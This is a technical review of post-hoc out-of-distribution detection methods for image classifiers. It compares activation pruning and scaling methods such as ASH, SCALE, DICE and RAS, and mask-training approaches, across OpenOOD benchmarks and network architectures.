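Pruning 90% of the activations lowers ImageNet accuracy from 76.13% to 74.98% if the system also uses the remaining activations for classification. Djurisic and colleagues suspected that overparameterised networks produce redundant features, but they had no firm explanation for why ASH works and publicly asked for one.

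### The argument that only scaling helps

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, argued that pruning harms detection and that scaling more than makes up for it. (This Xu is not the co-author of ITP.) Their method, SCALE, calculates the same ratio as ASH-S, $r=Q/Q_p$, but multiplies all the activations by $e^r$ without pruning any.

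A more concentrated vector, (9, 0.1, 0, 2, 0.6, 0.3), illustrates the argument. It adds up to 12, like the earlier vector, but its two largest activations make up 11 of that total, compared with 8 in the earlier vector. The table shows the totals after each edit.

| Method | Spread-out vector | Concentrated vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| ASH-P | 8 | 11 |
| ASH-S | 35.9 | 32.7 |
| SCALE | 53.8 | 35.7 |

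If ID images have more spread-out activations than OOD images, pruning alone moves the totals in the wrong direction. Scaling creates a gap of 18 in the right direction, but adding pruning reduces it to 3.

Whether ID activations really are more spread out depends, in the rectified-normal model, on the ratio of mean to standard deviation, $t=\mu/\sigma$. If $z_p$ is the point below which a fraction $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies, the largest activations make up this share of the total:

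$$\frac{Q_p}{Q} = \frac{(1-p)\,t+\varphi(z_p)}{t\,\Phi(t)+\varphi(t)}$$

At $p=0.85$ the share is 44% for $t=0.5$ and 35% for $t=1$, so SCALE would multiply the activations by about 9.6 and 16.9, respectively. So if $t$ is higher for ID images, they get the larger boost.

The published proof relies on rough approximations. One drops $\varphi(t)$ from the denominator, although $\varphi(t)$ makes up half of it when $t=0.5$. The conclusion holds without this approximation, because the exact share falls as $t$ rises whenever the pruning threshold is above zero. The proof's explanation for why scaling gets worse beyond the 85th percentile is less convincing. It requires the factor $C(p)=\varphi(z_p)/(1-p)$ to start falling, but this factor rises all the way to $p=1$. Xu and colleagues also suggest that the ratio becomes unreliable when it depends on too few activations, which is more plausible.

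SCALE is ASH-S without the pruning. With both at the same percentile on OpenOOD v1.5, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet, leaving out the pruning raised near-OOD AUROC from 79.63% to 81.36%, but far-OOD AUROC only from 96.47% to 96.53%. ASH-S was slightly better on Textures. SCALE also left accuracy at 76.18%, because multiplying all the activations by one positive number doesn't change which class has the largest logit, apart from any effect of the biases.

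The evidence on pruning alone is mixed. Xu and colleagues show AUROC falling steadily as pruning increases, whereas ASH-P raised it from 86.17% to 89.04% on the older ImageNet suite. The two results come from different OOD sets, which might explain the disagreement. The argument also covers only total activation, not negative weights. Removing a weakly active unit lowers the total, but it can raise the top logit if the unit's weight to that logit is negative.

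### When the condition fails

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) checked the condition in OpenOOD's four main setups. Three use a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The fourth uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In three of the four setups, the ratio of mean to standard deviation was higher for OOD images than for ID images. The exception appears to be ImageNet, since it was the only setup where OOD images had stronger peaks than ID images.

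Guglielmo and Masana also measured the shares $Q_p/Q$ directly. In the same three setups, the largest activations made up more of the total on ID images than on OOD images at most percentiles. At those percentiles, pruning removes less from ID images than from OOD images, while scaling boosts OOD images more. They conclude that pruning separates ID from OOD images better than scaling does over a broad range of percentiles.

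Their own detection results only partly support this. The table gives average AUROC, with the best percentile for each method.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 90.00 | 80.15 | 87.51 | 84.03 |
| ASH-P (pruning) | 89.47 | 80.34 | 88.02 | 85.44 |
| ASH-S (both) | 82.90 | 81.52 | 90.51 | 89.68 |
| SCALE (scaling) | 85.18 | 81.29 | 90.29 | 90.42 |

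On CIFAR-10, where the condition fails, scaling lowers AUROC by almost five points, as predicted. But scaling beats pruning in the other three setups, even though the condition also fails in two of them. One possible reason is that the shares were in the wrong order at most percentiles but not all, so tuning may have found one where scaling still worked.

Comparing ASH-S with SCALE tests more directly whether to prune once the activations are scaled. Pruning makes the result worse in two setups and slightly better in the other two, and the difference exceeds one point only on CIFAR-10. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that pruning harms detection.

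The ranking of SCALE and ASH can change between studies, even on a single benchmark. With DenseNet-101 on the six older CIFAR-10 sets, Xu and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 12.57% for SCALE and 15.05% for ASH-S. In *Catalyst* (2026), Hassan, Ngo and colleagues trained their own networks and got 19.88% for SCALE and 11.71% for ASH. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that the best way to reshape the features can vary with the OOD distribution, which is a more general reason to expect disagreement.

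### Newer forms of scaling

Catalyst shows how far scaling can go without pruning or the ratio $Q/Q_p$. In a convolutional network, each penultimate feature is usually the average of a grid of activations, called a channel. Hassan and colleagues take one statistic from each of the $n$ channels, such as its mean, standard deviation or maximum, and cap it at $c$. They then add up the results and multiply the OOD score by the sum:

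$$S^*(x) = S(x)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(s_i(x),\,c)$$

where $s_i$ is the chosen statistic for channel $i$. If the statistic is the mean, the sum is just the total of the capped features. On the older ImageNet suite, this alone lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 57.48% to 28.42%. SCALE did better, at 21.89%, but Catalyst combined with ReAct reached 17.02%. So total activation is a useful signal in itself, provided that a few peaks can't dominate it. The gains over SCALE were only marginal when the task was to tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

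*AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025) keeps SCALE's ratio but chooses the percentile separately for each image. It slightly changes a small share of the image's pixels and measures how much the strongest 1% of activations shift. These activations tend to shift more on OOD images, so an image with stable activations gets a high percentile and therefore a stronger boost. In the six-number example, keeping only the largest activation would give a factor of $e^{12/5}=11.0$ instead of 4.48.

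With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this raised near-OOD AUROC from SCALE's 74.20% to 78.98% and far-OOD AUROC from 95.39% to 96.14%. The shift alone reached only 72.32% near-OOD AUROC, so it helps by adding information to the other signals.

AdaSCALE does not fully solve the problem with SCALE's ratio. In Guglielmo and Masana's CIFAR-10 setup, its two versions had AUROCs of 86.70% and 77.76%, both below the plain energy score's 90.00%. Regmi had found small gains over the energy score on CIFAR-10 with two other networks, so the outcome depends on the network as well as the data.

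Weight pruning can still be part of a strong detector. *DAVIS*, from the same group as Catalyst, changes the features by using statistics such as each channel's maximum. Combined with DICE's mask, it had an FPR95 of 15.58% on CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet, compared with 39.12% for AdaSCALE. Because this comparison changes both the features and the mask, it doesn't show how much the mask contributed.

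### Why negative activations break the ratio

SCALE's ratio makes sense only if activations can't be negative. A ReLU guarantees this in ResNet-50, but ConvNeXt and vision transformers have no ReLU before the last layer. Of ten leading ImageNet models that Guglielmo and Masana list, only two have purely non-negative features.

Suppose the six activations are (5, 1, −4, 3, 2, −3). The positive and negative values largely cancel, so $Q$ is only 4, while the two largest add up to 8. The ratio is therefore 0.5, although it can never be less than 1 when all activations are non-negative. If the negative values outweighed the positive ones, the ratio would be negative and "scaling up" would shrink the features. With negative activations, the ratio reflects how much the positive and negative values cancel, so it is a poor measure of how concentrated the activations are.

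Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that on the transformers ViT and Swin the ratio no longer separated ID from OOD images and could be higher for OOD images. An earlier fix replaces negative activations with zero when calculating the ratio. Kim and colleagues use absolute values instead, which keeps the information in the negative activations. In the example, replacing negatives with zero gives 11/8 = 1.38, and using absolute values gives 18/9 = 2.

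Pruning has a related problem because ASH removes the lowest values, not those closest to zero, so strongly negative activations go first. These can be important evidence, since a negative activation multiplied by a negative weight raises a logit. *CORE* (2026) attributes ASH's failure on vision transformers to their lack of sparse features and describes its AUROC there as near chance. Guglielmo and Masana measured an AUROC of only 22% for ASH-P on ViT-B/16, which is well below chance and means that OOD images usually scored higher than ID images. Lack of sparsity can't fully explain why the ratio fails, since using absolute values restored the expected order on several networks without making their features sparser.

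Kim and colleagues also weaken the scaling when a large share of the contributions to the top logit is negative, because this share tends to be higher on OOD images. This can be consistent with DICE, which gains most of its advantage by deleting negative weights. Suppose an ID image has positive contributions of 10 and negative ones of 4, while an OOD image has 6 and 3. The OOD image has a higher negative share, but deleting the negative contributions still widens the gap between the logits from 3 to 4.

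### Giving every image the same activation values

Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), the method that Guglielmo and Masana propose, avoids the ratio entirely. It uses only the order of an image's activations:

1. Sort the activations of each image in a sample of ID data from largest to smallest.
2. Average the sorted lists position by position to get a reference profile.
3. For a new image, give the profile's largest value to the most active unit, the second largest to the next, and so on.
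4. Compute the energy score from the new features.

If the profile is (4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0), the spread-out vector (5, 0.5, 0, 3, 2, 1.5) becomes (4, 0.5, 0, 3, 2, 1). The concentrated vector (9, 0.1, 0, 2, 0.6, 0.3) ranks its units in the same order, so it becomes the same vector. RAS therefore can't distinguish two images that differ only in the sizes of their activations, which SCALE relies on. However, RAS has no percentile to tune and works with negative activations. On ViT-B/16, it raised the energy score's AUROC from 72.35% to 81.48%.

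RAS improves detection by making the scores less variable. On ImageNet, the gap between the average ID and OOD scores shrank from 4.85 to 4.39. But the standard deviation fell by 29% for ID images and by about 25% for OOD images, which more than made up for the smaller gap. Sun and Li had also used reduced variance to explain why DICE works.

Guglielmo and Masana also tested lowering and raising activations separately. On ImageNet, lowering the activations that were above the profile raised average AUROC by 2.01 points, and raising those below it gained 2.17. The full method, which does both, gained 2.86. The gain from raising activations counts against the idea that weak activations are mainly noise that a detector should remove. On CIFAR-10, however, lowering alone gained 1.53 points and the full method only 0.20.

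In the four standard setups, RAS had a higher AUROC than SCALE on CIFAR-10 (90.24% compared with 85.18%) and CIFAR-100 (82.09% compared with 81.29%). SCALE was better by 0.8 points on ImageNet-200 and by almost four points on ImageNet. This fits the difference between the methods, because ImageNet is where the activation sizes that RAS discards separate ID from OOD images in the way SCALE relies on.

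The results for individual CIFAR-10 test sets also differ from those of weight pruning. RAS lowered AUROC by 2.97 points on SVHN and by 1.95 on MNIST. It raised AUROC by 2.42 points on Places365, where all the weight-pruning rules had a higher FPR95 than the energy score. However, the RAS results are for a ResNet-18, while the weight-pruning results are for a DenseNet.

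## Results on later benchmarks and other architectures

Most of the gains from pruning were measured on test suites and networks that each method's creators chose. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, for example, DICE cut the average FPR95 over four OOD sets from 58.41% to 34.75%. On OpenOOD v1.5, DICE does slightly worse than the unpruned energy score on most measures, and much worse on some newer networks. ITP and ASH keep much of their advantage with ResNet-50, but ASH fails on most newer architectures.

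### ResNet-50 on OpenOOD v1.5

Xu and Yang list results for several methods on the ImageNet part of the benchmark. They ran ITP themselves and copied the other results from the OpenOOD leaderboard.

| Method | Near-OOD FPR | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 68.56 | 75.89 | 38.40 | 89.47 |
| DICE | 72.43 | 73.07 | 41.83 | 90.95 |
| ITP | 67.52 | 77.38 | 27.42 | 94.17 |
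| ITP + ReAct | 65.77 | 77.60 | 23.26 | 94.79 |
| ASH | 63.32 | 78.17 | 19.49 | 95.74 |

DICE does worse than energy on everything except far-OOD AUROC. (Xu and Yang print 90.25% for that figure, but their results for the three far-OOD sets average 90.95%, which is also the value that Zhang and colleagues report.)

The FPR columns are not comparable with the older 34.75%, because OpenOOD's FPR is the share of ID images flagged as OOD, while the older figure is the share of OOD images accepted as ID. The difference matters a great deal on iNaturalist, which belongs to both suites. DICE more than halved the FPR95 on iNaturalist in Sun and Li's tests, but on OpenOOD it raises the FPR from 31.33% to 33.37%. AUROC, which is the same under both conventions, improves in both cases, from 89.95% to 94.49% in Sun and Li's tests and from 90.63% to 92.54% on OpenOOD.

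The two versions of FPR can disagree because they depend on different parts of the score distributions. Suppose a mask lowers the scores of 90 of 100 OOD images far below those of every ID image but leaves the other ten above most ID images. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images then accepts only those ten OOD images, so FPR95 is 10%. But a threshold that flags 95 of the 100 OOD images has to flag five of those ten, and therefore flags most ID images too. DICE could easily have this effect, since deleting a negative weight greatly raises the score of any OOD image that strongly activates that weight's unit.

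The metric explains only part of the change, however. DICE's effect on AUROC also depends on the OOD set:

| OOD set | In the older suite | Energy AUROC | DICE AUROC | ITP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Yes | 90.63 | 92.54 | 96.31 |
| Textures | Yes | 88.70 | 92.04 | 94.51 |
| OpenImage-O | No | 89.06 | 88.26 | 91.67 |
| NINCO | No | 79.70 | 76.01 | 81.43 |
| SSB-hard | No | 72.08 | 70.13 | 73.33 |

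DICE helps on the two test sets from the older suite and hurts on the other three. Differences in difficulty can't fully explain this, because the energy score does about as well on OpenImage-O as on Textures. One possible reason is that researchers tend to develop and publish methods that work on the standard test sets, even without tuning on those sets, but five sets are too few to confirm this.

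ITP improves AUROC on all five sets, but its average gain over energy is smaller than on the older suite, at 1.5 points on near-OOD and 4.7 on far-OOD compared with 8.4. It also falls behind ASH, which it roughly matched on the older suite. The comparison slightly favours ASH, because OpenOOD tunes its methods on held-out images from OpenImage-O, while Xu and Yang kept the settings they had chosen with Gaussian noise. ITP's FPR figures are less certain than its AUROC, because Xu and Yang define FPR95 with ID as the positive class and don't say whether they switched to OpenOOD's convention for this table.

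DICE regains an advantage in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, which counts corrupted and restyled photographs of the familiar classes as ID. In Guglielmo and Masana's ImageNet results, energy's average AUROC drops from 84.03% on the standard test to 66.67% on this one, while DICE's drops from 83.80% to 71.43%. DICE's AUROC matches or exceeds energy's on all five OOD sets, but its average FPR is still slightly higher, at 70.41% versus 68.82%. ASH does better than both, with an AUROC of 76.25%. Pruning therefore seems to make the score somewhat less sensitive to changes in image style, although none of these detectors performs well on the full-spectrum test.

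### The same OOD sets with a different network

On ImageNet, the choice of OOD sets goes a long way towards explaining why DICE's gain disappeared. On CIFAR-10 it doesn't. With OpenOOD's ResNet-18, DICE lowers the average AUROC from 90.00% to 82.27% and does worse than energy on all six OOD sets. Three of those sets also belong to the older suite, on which Sun and Li tested a DenseNet-101:

| OOD set | DenseNet-101, energy | DenseNet-101, DICE | ResNet-18, energy | ResNet-18, DICE |
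|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.99 | 95.90 | 91.79 | 90.02 |
| Textures | 86.43 | 88.18 | 89.47 | 81.86 |
| Places365 | 91.64 | 89.13 | 89.25 | 74.67 |

The mask improves AUROC on SVHN and Textures for one network and lowers it for the other. On Places365 it lowers AUROC for both, but by almost six times as much for the ResNet-18. The mask's effect must therefore depend on the network, how it was trained or the sparsity level.

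The ResNet-18 architecture is not the problem by itself. Hassan and colleagues re-evaluated DICE on networks that its original paper didn't cover, using the older suites and the selection procedures from the original papers:

| Network | ID data | Energy FPR95 | DICE FPR95 | Energy AUROC | DICE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 35.50 | 30.98 | 94.17 | 94.69 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 70.21 | 55.66 | 83.54 | 85.97 |
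| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 57.20 | 39.12 | 86.84 | 89.96 |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 50.68 | 38.67 | 87.60 | 89.65 |

DICE beats energy in all four cases, so its original gains were not limited to the networks Sun and Li chose. But the gain on CIFAR-10 is small and unreliable. DICE slightly raised the FPR95 of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that Sun, Qiu and colleagues tested.

Random differences between training runs affect DICE more than the energy score. OpenOOD trains three copies of each CIFAR network. Across the three CIFAR-10 copies, the standard deviation of AUROC on Places365 is 0.78 points for energy and 4.98 for DICE. Averaged over the six sets, the standard deviations are 0.99 for energy and 2.80 for DICE. The 7.7-point loss is too large to be explained by one unusual training run, but a comparison based on a single network could easily be wrong by a few points.

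### Newer architectures

Guglielmo and Masana compared pruning and clipping methods in eight setups, including some with EfficientNet and ConvNeXt, which are convolutional networks newer than ResNet. The table gives the average AUROC and the number of features entering each network's last layer.

| Network | ID data | Features | Negative features | Energy | DICE | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
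| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 512 | No | 90.00 | 82.27 | 89.31 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 512 | No | 80.15 | 79.80 | 80.52 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200 | 512 | No | 87.51 | 87.19 | 88.13 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2,048 | No | 84.03 | 83.80 | 87.15 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet | 1,280 | Slightly | 76.76 | 43.32 | 84.27 |
| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet | 768 | Yes | 69.36 | 57.78 | 77.87 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 1,024 | Yes | 59.36 | 58.10 | 80.85 |
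| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 768 | Yes | 72.35 | 75.53 | 79.12 |

DICE does worse than energy in seven of the eight setups, although in three of them the difference is less than half a point. ReAct does better than energy in seven. Capping large activations therefore carries over to new networks much better than deleting weights does.

Deleting small activations does even worse on some of these networks. ASH-P, the version of ASH that only prunes, has an AUROC of 63.24% on EfficientNet-B0, 31.68% on ConvNeXt-T and 16.89% on ConvNeXt-B. The last two are far below chance, like its result on ViT-B/16.

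The number of features doesn't predict where DICE works. Chen et al. and Sun both suggested that pruning helps more when the last layer is wider. But DICE lowers AUROC by 11.6 points on ConvNeXt-T and raises it by 3.2 points on ViT-B/16, although both have 768 features.

Negative features are a more plausible cause, because they interfere with how DICE ranks weights. Suppose a unit's activation is 2 on half of the training images and −2 on the other half. Its average is zero, so DICE estimates that its weights contribute nothing and deletes them before any weight with a positive average contribution, even though the unit may be one of the most informative in the network. This can't happen after a ReLU, because a unit with an average of zero is never active on the training images.

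Negative features can't explain all the results either. ViT-B/16 also has them, and DICE helps there. The largest loss is on EfficientNet-B0, whose features can be only slightly negative because its activation function, SiLU, never goes below about −0.28. DICE's AUROC on that network is 43.32%, which is worse than guessing, while ReAct reaches 84.27% with the same features. The features therefore contain useful information that DICE's mask destroys, but Guglielmo and Masana did not investigate why.

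### Two results for ViT-B/16

Chen and colleagues also tested DICE on ViT-B/16, and their results look as if they came from a different network:

| Study | Energy FPR | DICE FPR | Energy AUROC | DICE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 32.09 | 28.40 | 92.71 | 93.91 |
| Guglielmo and Masana | 88.48 | 65.23 | 72.35 | 75.53 |

The FPR figures probably follow different conventions, since Guglielmo and Masana's results for energy on ResNet-50 match OpenOOD's. That would not explain the 20-point gap in energy's AUROC. Chen and colleagues used the four older OOD sets, while Guglielmo and Masana used the five from OpenOOD v1.5, but with ResNet-50, energy's average AUROC is only about two points higher on the older sets (86.17% versus 84.03%). Unless the newer sets are unusually hard for transformers, most of the gap must come from differences in the trained weights.

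Chen and colleagues used weights from timm, an open-source collection of image models, while Guglielmo and Masana used different weights from PyTorch's torchvision library. Timm's usual weights for this model were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, whereas torchvision's default weights were trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If Chen and colleagues used the usual timm weights, their network had probably learned to recognise many of the plants and scenes in the OOD sets. That would help explain why the plain energy score accepted only 7.61% of iNaturalist images, compared with 55.72% for ResNet-50.

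Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training can matter more than architecture. They compared three classifiers built on the same size of vision transformer, including one with ordinary supervised training on ImageNet and one that trained only a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels. The DINOv2 version was better at detecting OOD images in every test. High accuracy alone did not have this effect, since the supervised ViT-B/16 was more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet's test images (81.14% compared with 76.18%) but not noticeably better at OOD detection.

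DICE raised AUROC in both studies, by 1.2 points in one and 3.2 in the other. This makes the far worse result from Sun, Qiu and colleagues look more like an exception, though it doesn't explain that result. The size of DICE's improvement is hard to interpret without the baseline. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, DICE lowered FPR by 23 points, but the resulting detector was still much weaker than Chen and colleagues' detector before any pruning.

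### Training recipes

According to OpenOOD's leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), the benchmark's ResNet-50 uses torchvision's original ImageNet weights. Sun and Li also used PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-50, so a difference in weights is unlikely to explain DICE's different results on ImageNet.

The training recipes did differ on CIFAR, where the DenseNet-101 in the older tests was trained with a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate that dropped in steps, while OpenOOD's ResNet-18 was trained with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that fell smoothly. Weight decay could well affect DICE, since it is one reason many last-layer weights are negative. But the architecture also differed, so this comparison can't separate its effect from that of the training recipe.

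Zhang and colleagues trained one architecture, ResNet-50, with several kinds of data augmentation, which alters training images to make a classifier more robust. They didn't include DICE, but the effect on ASH was large. The table gives AUROC on ImageNet's near-OOD sets.

| Training | MSP | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.02 | 77.38 | 78.17 |
| AugMix | 77.49 | 79.94 | 82.16 |
| PixMix | 76.86 | 79.12 | 78.92 |
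| RegMixup | 77.04 | 77.68 | 78.45 |

AugMix combines several random distortions of each image, PixMix blends images with fractals and other patterns, and RegMixup adds blends of two training images. With AugMix, ASH's lead over MSP grows from 2.2 points to 4.7. With RegMixup, it shrinks to 1.4. ReAct overtakes ASH with PixMix, which lowers ASH's AUROC on the far-OOD sets from 95.74% to 92.17% but slightly improves MSP. A ranking of pruning methods on one set of weights may therefore not hold after a team retrains the same network with different augmentation.

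*One Model, Many Behaviors* examines this problem on a larger scale, adding 56 ImageNet checkpoints to the OpenOOD framework. Guglielmo and Masana suspect that the network also affects the activation patterns these methods depend on, because their three ResNet-18 setups shared one pattern and their ResNet-50 showed the opposite. Their evidence is limited, however, because the ResNet-50 differed from the other setups in both training data and architecture.

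### Tuning

DICE performs poorly on OpenOOD despite having suitable tuning data. Sun and Li chose the sparsity level using random noise, whereas OpenOOD uses real OOD images that resemble some of the test images. For CIFAR-10, the tuning images come from 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet, and the rest of Tiny ImageNet is one of the test sets. DICE still has an AUROC of only 79.67% on that test set, compared with 88.80% for energy.

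DICE with a sparsity level of zero is identical to the energy score, so a search that included zero could have ended up nine points worse only if the tuning images were badly misleading. That seems unlikely when they come from the same collection. The search probably covered only levels that delete a substantial share of the weights. The same reasoning applies to EfficientNet-B0, where Guglielmo and Masana report each method at its best setting and DICE still loses 33 points.

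A team that wants to use DICE can include the unpruned layer among the options it tests on held-out OOD images, and prune only if that clearly helps. This would have avoided most of the large losses in these tests, but it requires OOD images that resemble the ones the system will encounter. Random noise may be a poor substitute, because a mask can help separate noise from photographs without helping to separate one kind of photograph from another.

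### Who ran the experiments

There is fairly strong evidence that DICE's original gains are real. Hassan and colleagues reproduced them on the older benchmark suites with several other networks, and they had no reason to favor DICE because they were proposing a competing method.

The evidence that the gains don't carry over to OpenOOD v1.5 is also strong, but it comes from fewer experiments than it might seem. Guglielmo and Masana's DICE results for the four standard OpenOOD setups match the leaderboard to two decimal places, so they are almost certainly the same measurements. Their results for EfficientNet, ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 are new. Sun and Li, who created DICE, also co-authored OpenOOD v1.5, so the benchmark's results are not strictly independent of them. If anything, this makes the unfavourable results more credible, since Sun and Li had good reason to make sure the benchmark ran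 their method correctly.

The evidence for ITP's advantage on OpenOOD comes only from Xu and Yang's own runs, and OPNP's results on ViT-B/16 come only from those of Chen and colleagues. The benchmark tables from Zhang and colleagues and from Guglielmo and Masana don't include OPNP, LINe or ITP. The only check of LINe, by Sun, Qiu and colleagues, was partial and unfavourable.

All of these experiments use image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues planned to extend OpenOOD to object detection, image segmentation and language in its next version. The results above give little basis for predicting how pruning would do on those tasks, since it can improve detection for one image classifier and worsen it for another trained on the same data.

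## Pruning the whole network, or training only a mask or an added layer

Deleting weights in earlier layers changes the features, which a mask on the last layer does not, so it has more potential to improve or damage detection. Another option is to leave the classifier unchanged and train a small addition, such as a mask or an extra layer.

### Compression pruning on a whole network

Koda, Zolfit and colleagues (2023) report in *Pros and Cons of Weight Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ordinary weight pruning can improve detection in trained networks for images, text and tabular data, without retraining. Detection improved more with a score based on the Mahalanobis distance than with scores based on the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's hidden features lie from the class averages, giving more weight to directions in which ID features vary little. DICE's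 mask could not improve such a score, because the mask leaves those features unchanged.

Koda and colleagues also found that pruned networks tend to extract global features of an input, which helped with inputs very unlike the training data. Many weights that were useless for classification were useful for detection. Compression methods delete those weights, so a compressed network could keep its accuracy but become a worse detector. Sun and Li had found, conversely, that some weights in the last layer help classification but harm detection.

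Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks*, compared eight pruning algorithms on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Algorithm | When it prunes | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Before training | Deletes weights with little estimated effect on the loss |
| GraSP | Before training | Tries to increase the flow of gradients |
| CroPit | Before training | Tries to preserve the flow of gradients |
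| Edge-popup | Before training | Learns a mask over random weights, which stay fixed |
| EarlyCroP | Early in training | Same rule as CroPit |
| IMP | During training, in repeated rounds | Deletes the smallest weights |
| SNIP-After | After training | Same rule as SNIP |
| Edge-popup-After | After training | Learns a mask over trained weights |

SNIP estimates how much the loss $L$ would change if a weight $w$ became zero. It uses the linear approximation $|w\,\partial L/\partial w|$, the absolute value of the weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to it.

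With MSP as the OOD score, the dense network had an AUROC of 90.3% on SVHN and 83.3% on CIFAR-100. Almost all of the pruned networks except Edge-popup's stayed close to these levels, roughly as expected, since most of the algorithms are designed to preserve how the network trains or what it outputs. Making a whole network sparse therefore does not by itself improve detection. However, MSP may understate the benefit, since ITP also improved detection far less with MSP than with the energy score. Pruning a smaller network trained on handwritten digits made it noticeably worse at detecting characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets.

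Only the two "After" algorithms start from a trained classifier. The other six need a new training run. SNIP-After is post hoc as long as nobody trains the remaining weights after pruning.

Ayle and colleagues also turned SNIP's rule into an OOD score, SensNorm, which doesn't delete any weights. They computed $w\,\partial L/\partial w$ for every weight on the training data, without taking the absolute value, and measured how far the values for new images were from the training values. For single images, SensNorm's AUROC was 93.7% on SVHN and 85.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.3% and 83.3% for MSP. For batches of five images, it reached 99.9% and 99.2%, but this assumes that unfamiliar images arrive together. SensNorm is post hoc, but it needs a backward pass for every input.

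Their results for generative models were mixed. Glow, a model that estimates how likely an image is, can assign higher likelihoods to OOD images than to ID ones. Pruning 90% of each layer corrected this when Glow was trained on pictures of clothing and the OOD images were handwritten digits. It did not help when the ID images were photographs of objects or faces and the OOD images came from SVHN.

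### Edge-popup and the OOD images it needs

Edge-popup learns which weights to keep. Applied to a trained network, it works as follows:

1. Freeze all the weights and give each one a random score.
2. Keep the weights with the highest scores, for example the top half, and set the rest to zero.
3. Run a batch of images through the masked network and compute a loss.
4. Use the gradient to update the scores of all the weights, including the deleted ones, and return to step 2.

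A deleted weight can therefore return if its score rises. The loss determines what the mask is good at. For OOD detection, Ayle and colleagues used

$$\mathcal{L} = H\left(f(X),Y\right) + H\left(f(X'),U\right)$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, $X$ is a batch of training images with labels $Y$, $X'$ is a batch of OOD images, and $U$ assigns equal probability to every class. The second term rewards the mask for making the network unsure about the OOD images. They also trained masks for two other purposes, again deleting 50% of the weights:

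| Network | Extra images used to train the mask | AUROC on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | None | 90.3 |
| Mask for OOD detection | OOD images | 99.7 |
| Mask for robustness to natural distortions | Training images with added noise | 78.0 |
| Mask for robustness to attacks | Training images altered to fool the network | 77.6 |

The paper does not name the source of the OOD images used in the loss, and the only OOD sets it lists for CIFAR-10 are SVHN and CIFAR-100. If the images came from SVHN, the mask was trained and tested on the same task of separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN, so 99.7% is weak evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar inputs in general. If they came from CIFAR-100, the result is more impressive, but the mask was still trained on OOD images, while DICE and ASH are not.

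Results from the other two masks suggest that the OOD images caused the gain. Without those images, the same algorithm at the same sparsity lowered AUROC by more than 12 points, so deleting half of the weights is not enough to improve OOD detection. A mask trained only on ID data might still work, since neither of these masks was meant for OOD detection.

Ayle and colleagues conclude that a trained dense network contains sparse subnetworks that are better detectors. This is literally true, but Edge-popup can also find working classifiers among untrained weights, because selecting a mask over millions of weights is itself a powerful form of training. Edge-popup-After is therefore post hoc only in the sense that the surviving weights keep their values.

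### Returning to an earlier stage of training

A mask can also help without any OOD images. In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) tracked OOD detection during training and found that it was best at an intermediate stage. In one CIFAR-10 run, FPR95 was low around epoch 60 of 100 and then rose, even though the loss on ID test images kept falling, so this wasn't overfitting in the usual sense. They attribute the rise to the network learning atypical training images late in training, which also makes it more confident on OOD images.

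Their method tries to undo this last stage in a finished network. It first needs a target for the training loss, because the loss of a finished network is close to zero. They set this target by deleting a small random share of the weights in every layer (0.5% to 3% worked well) and measuring the average loss of the damaged network, $\hat\ell$. Atypical images are the most sensitive to such damage, so $\hat\ell$ approximates the loss before the network learned them.

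They then minimise

$$\left|\ell(f)-\hat\ell\,\right|+\hat\ell$$

where $\ell(f)$ is the current training loss. Suppose the finished network has a loss of 0.01 and the damaged one a loss of 0.15. The optimiser raises the loss until it reaches 0.15, and lowers it again if it overshoots. The added $\hat\ell$ is constant and has no effect on the result.

Unleashing Mask (UM) does this by changing the network's weights, so it isn't post hoc. UMAP instead freezes the weights and trains a mask to reach the target loss, using only the original training data. The original network can still classify the accepted images. The table gives averages over the OOD sets. All results use the energy score.

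| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 42.69 | 92.07 | 94.01 | 78.46 | 76.29 | 74.86 |
| UM | 33.29 | 93.73 | 92.80 | 74.05 | 76.22 | 64.55 |
| UMAP | 30.71 | 93.97 | 94.01 | 72.21 | 75.57 | 74.86 |

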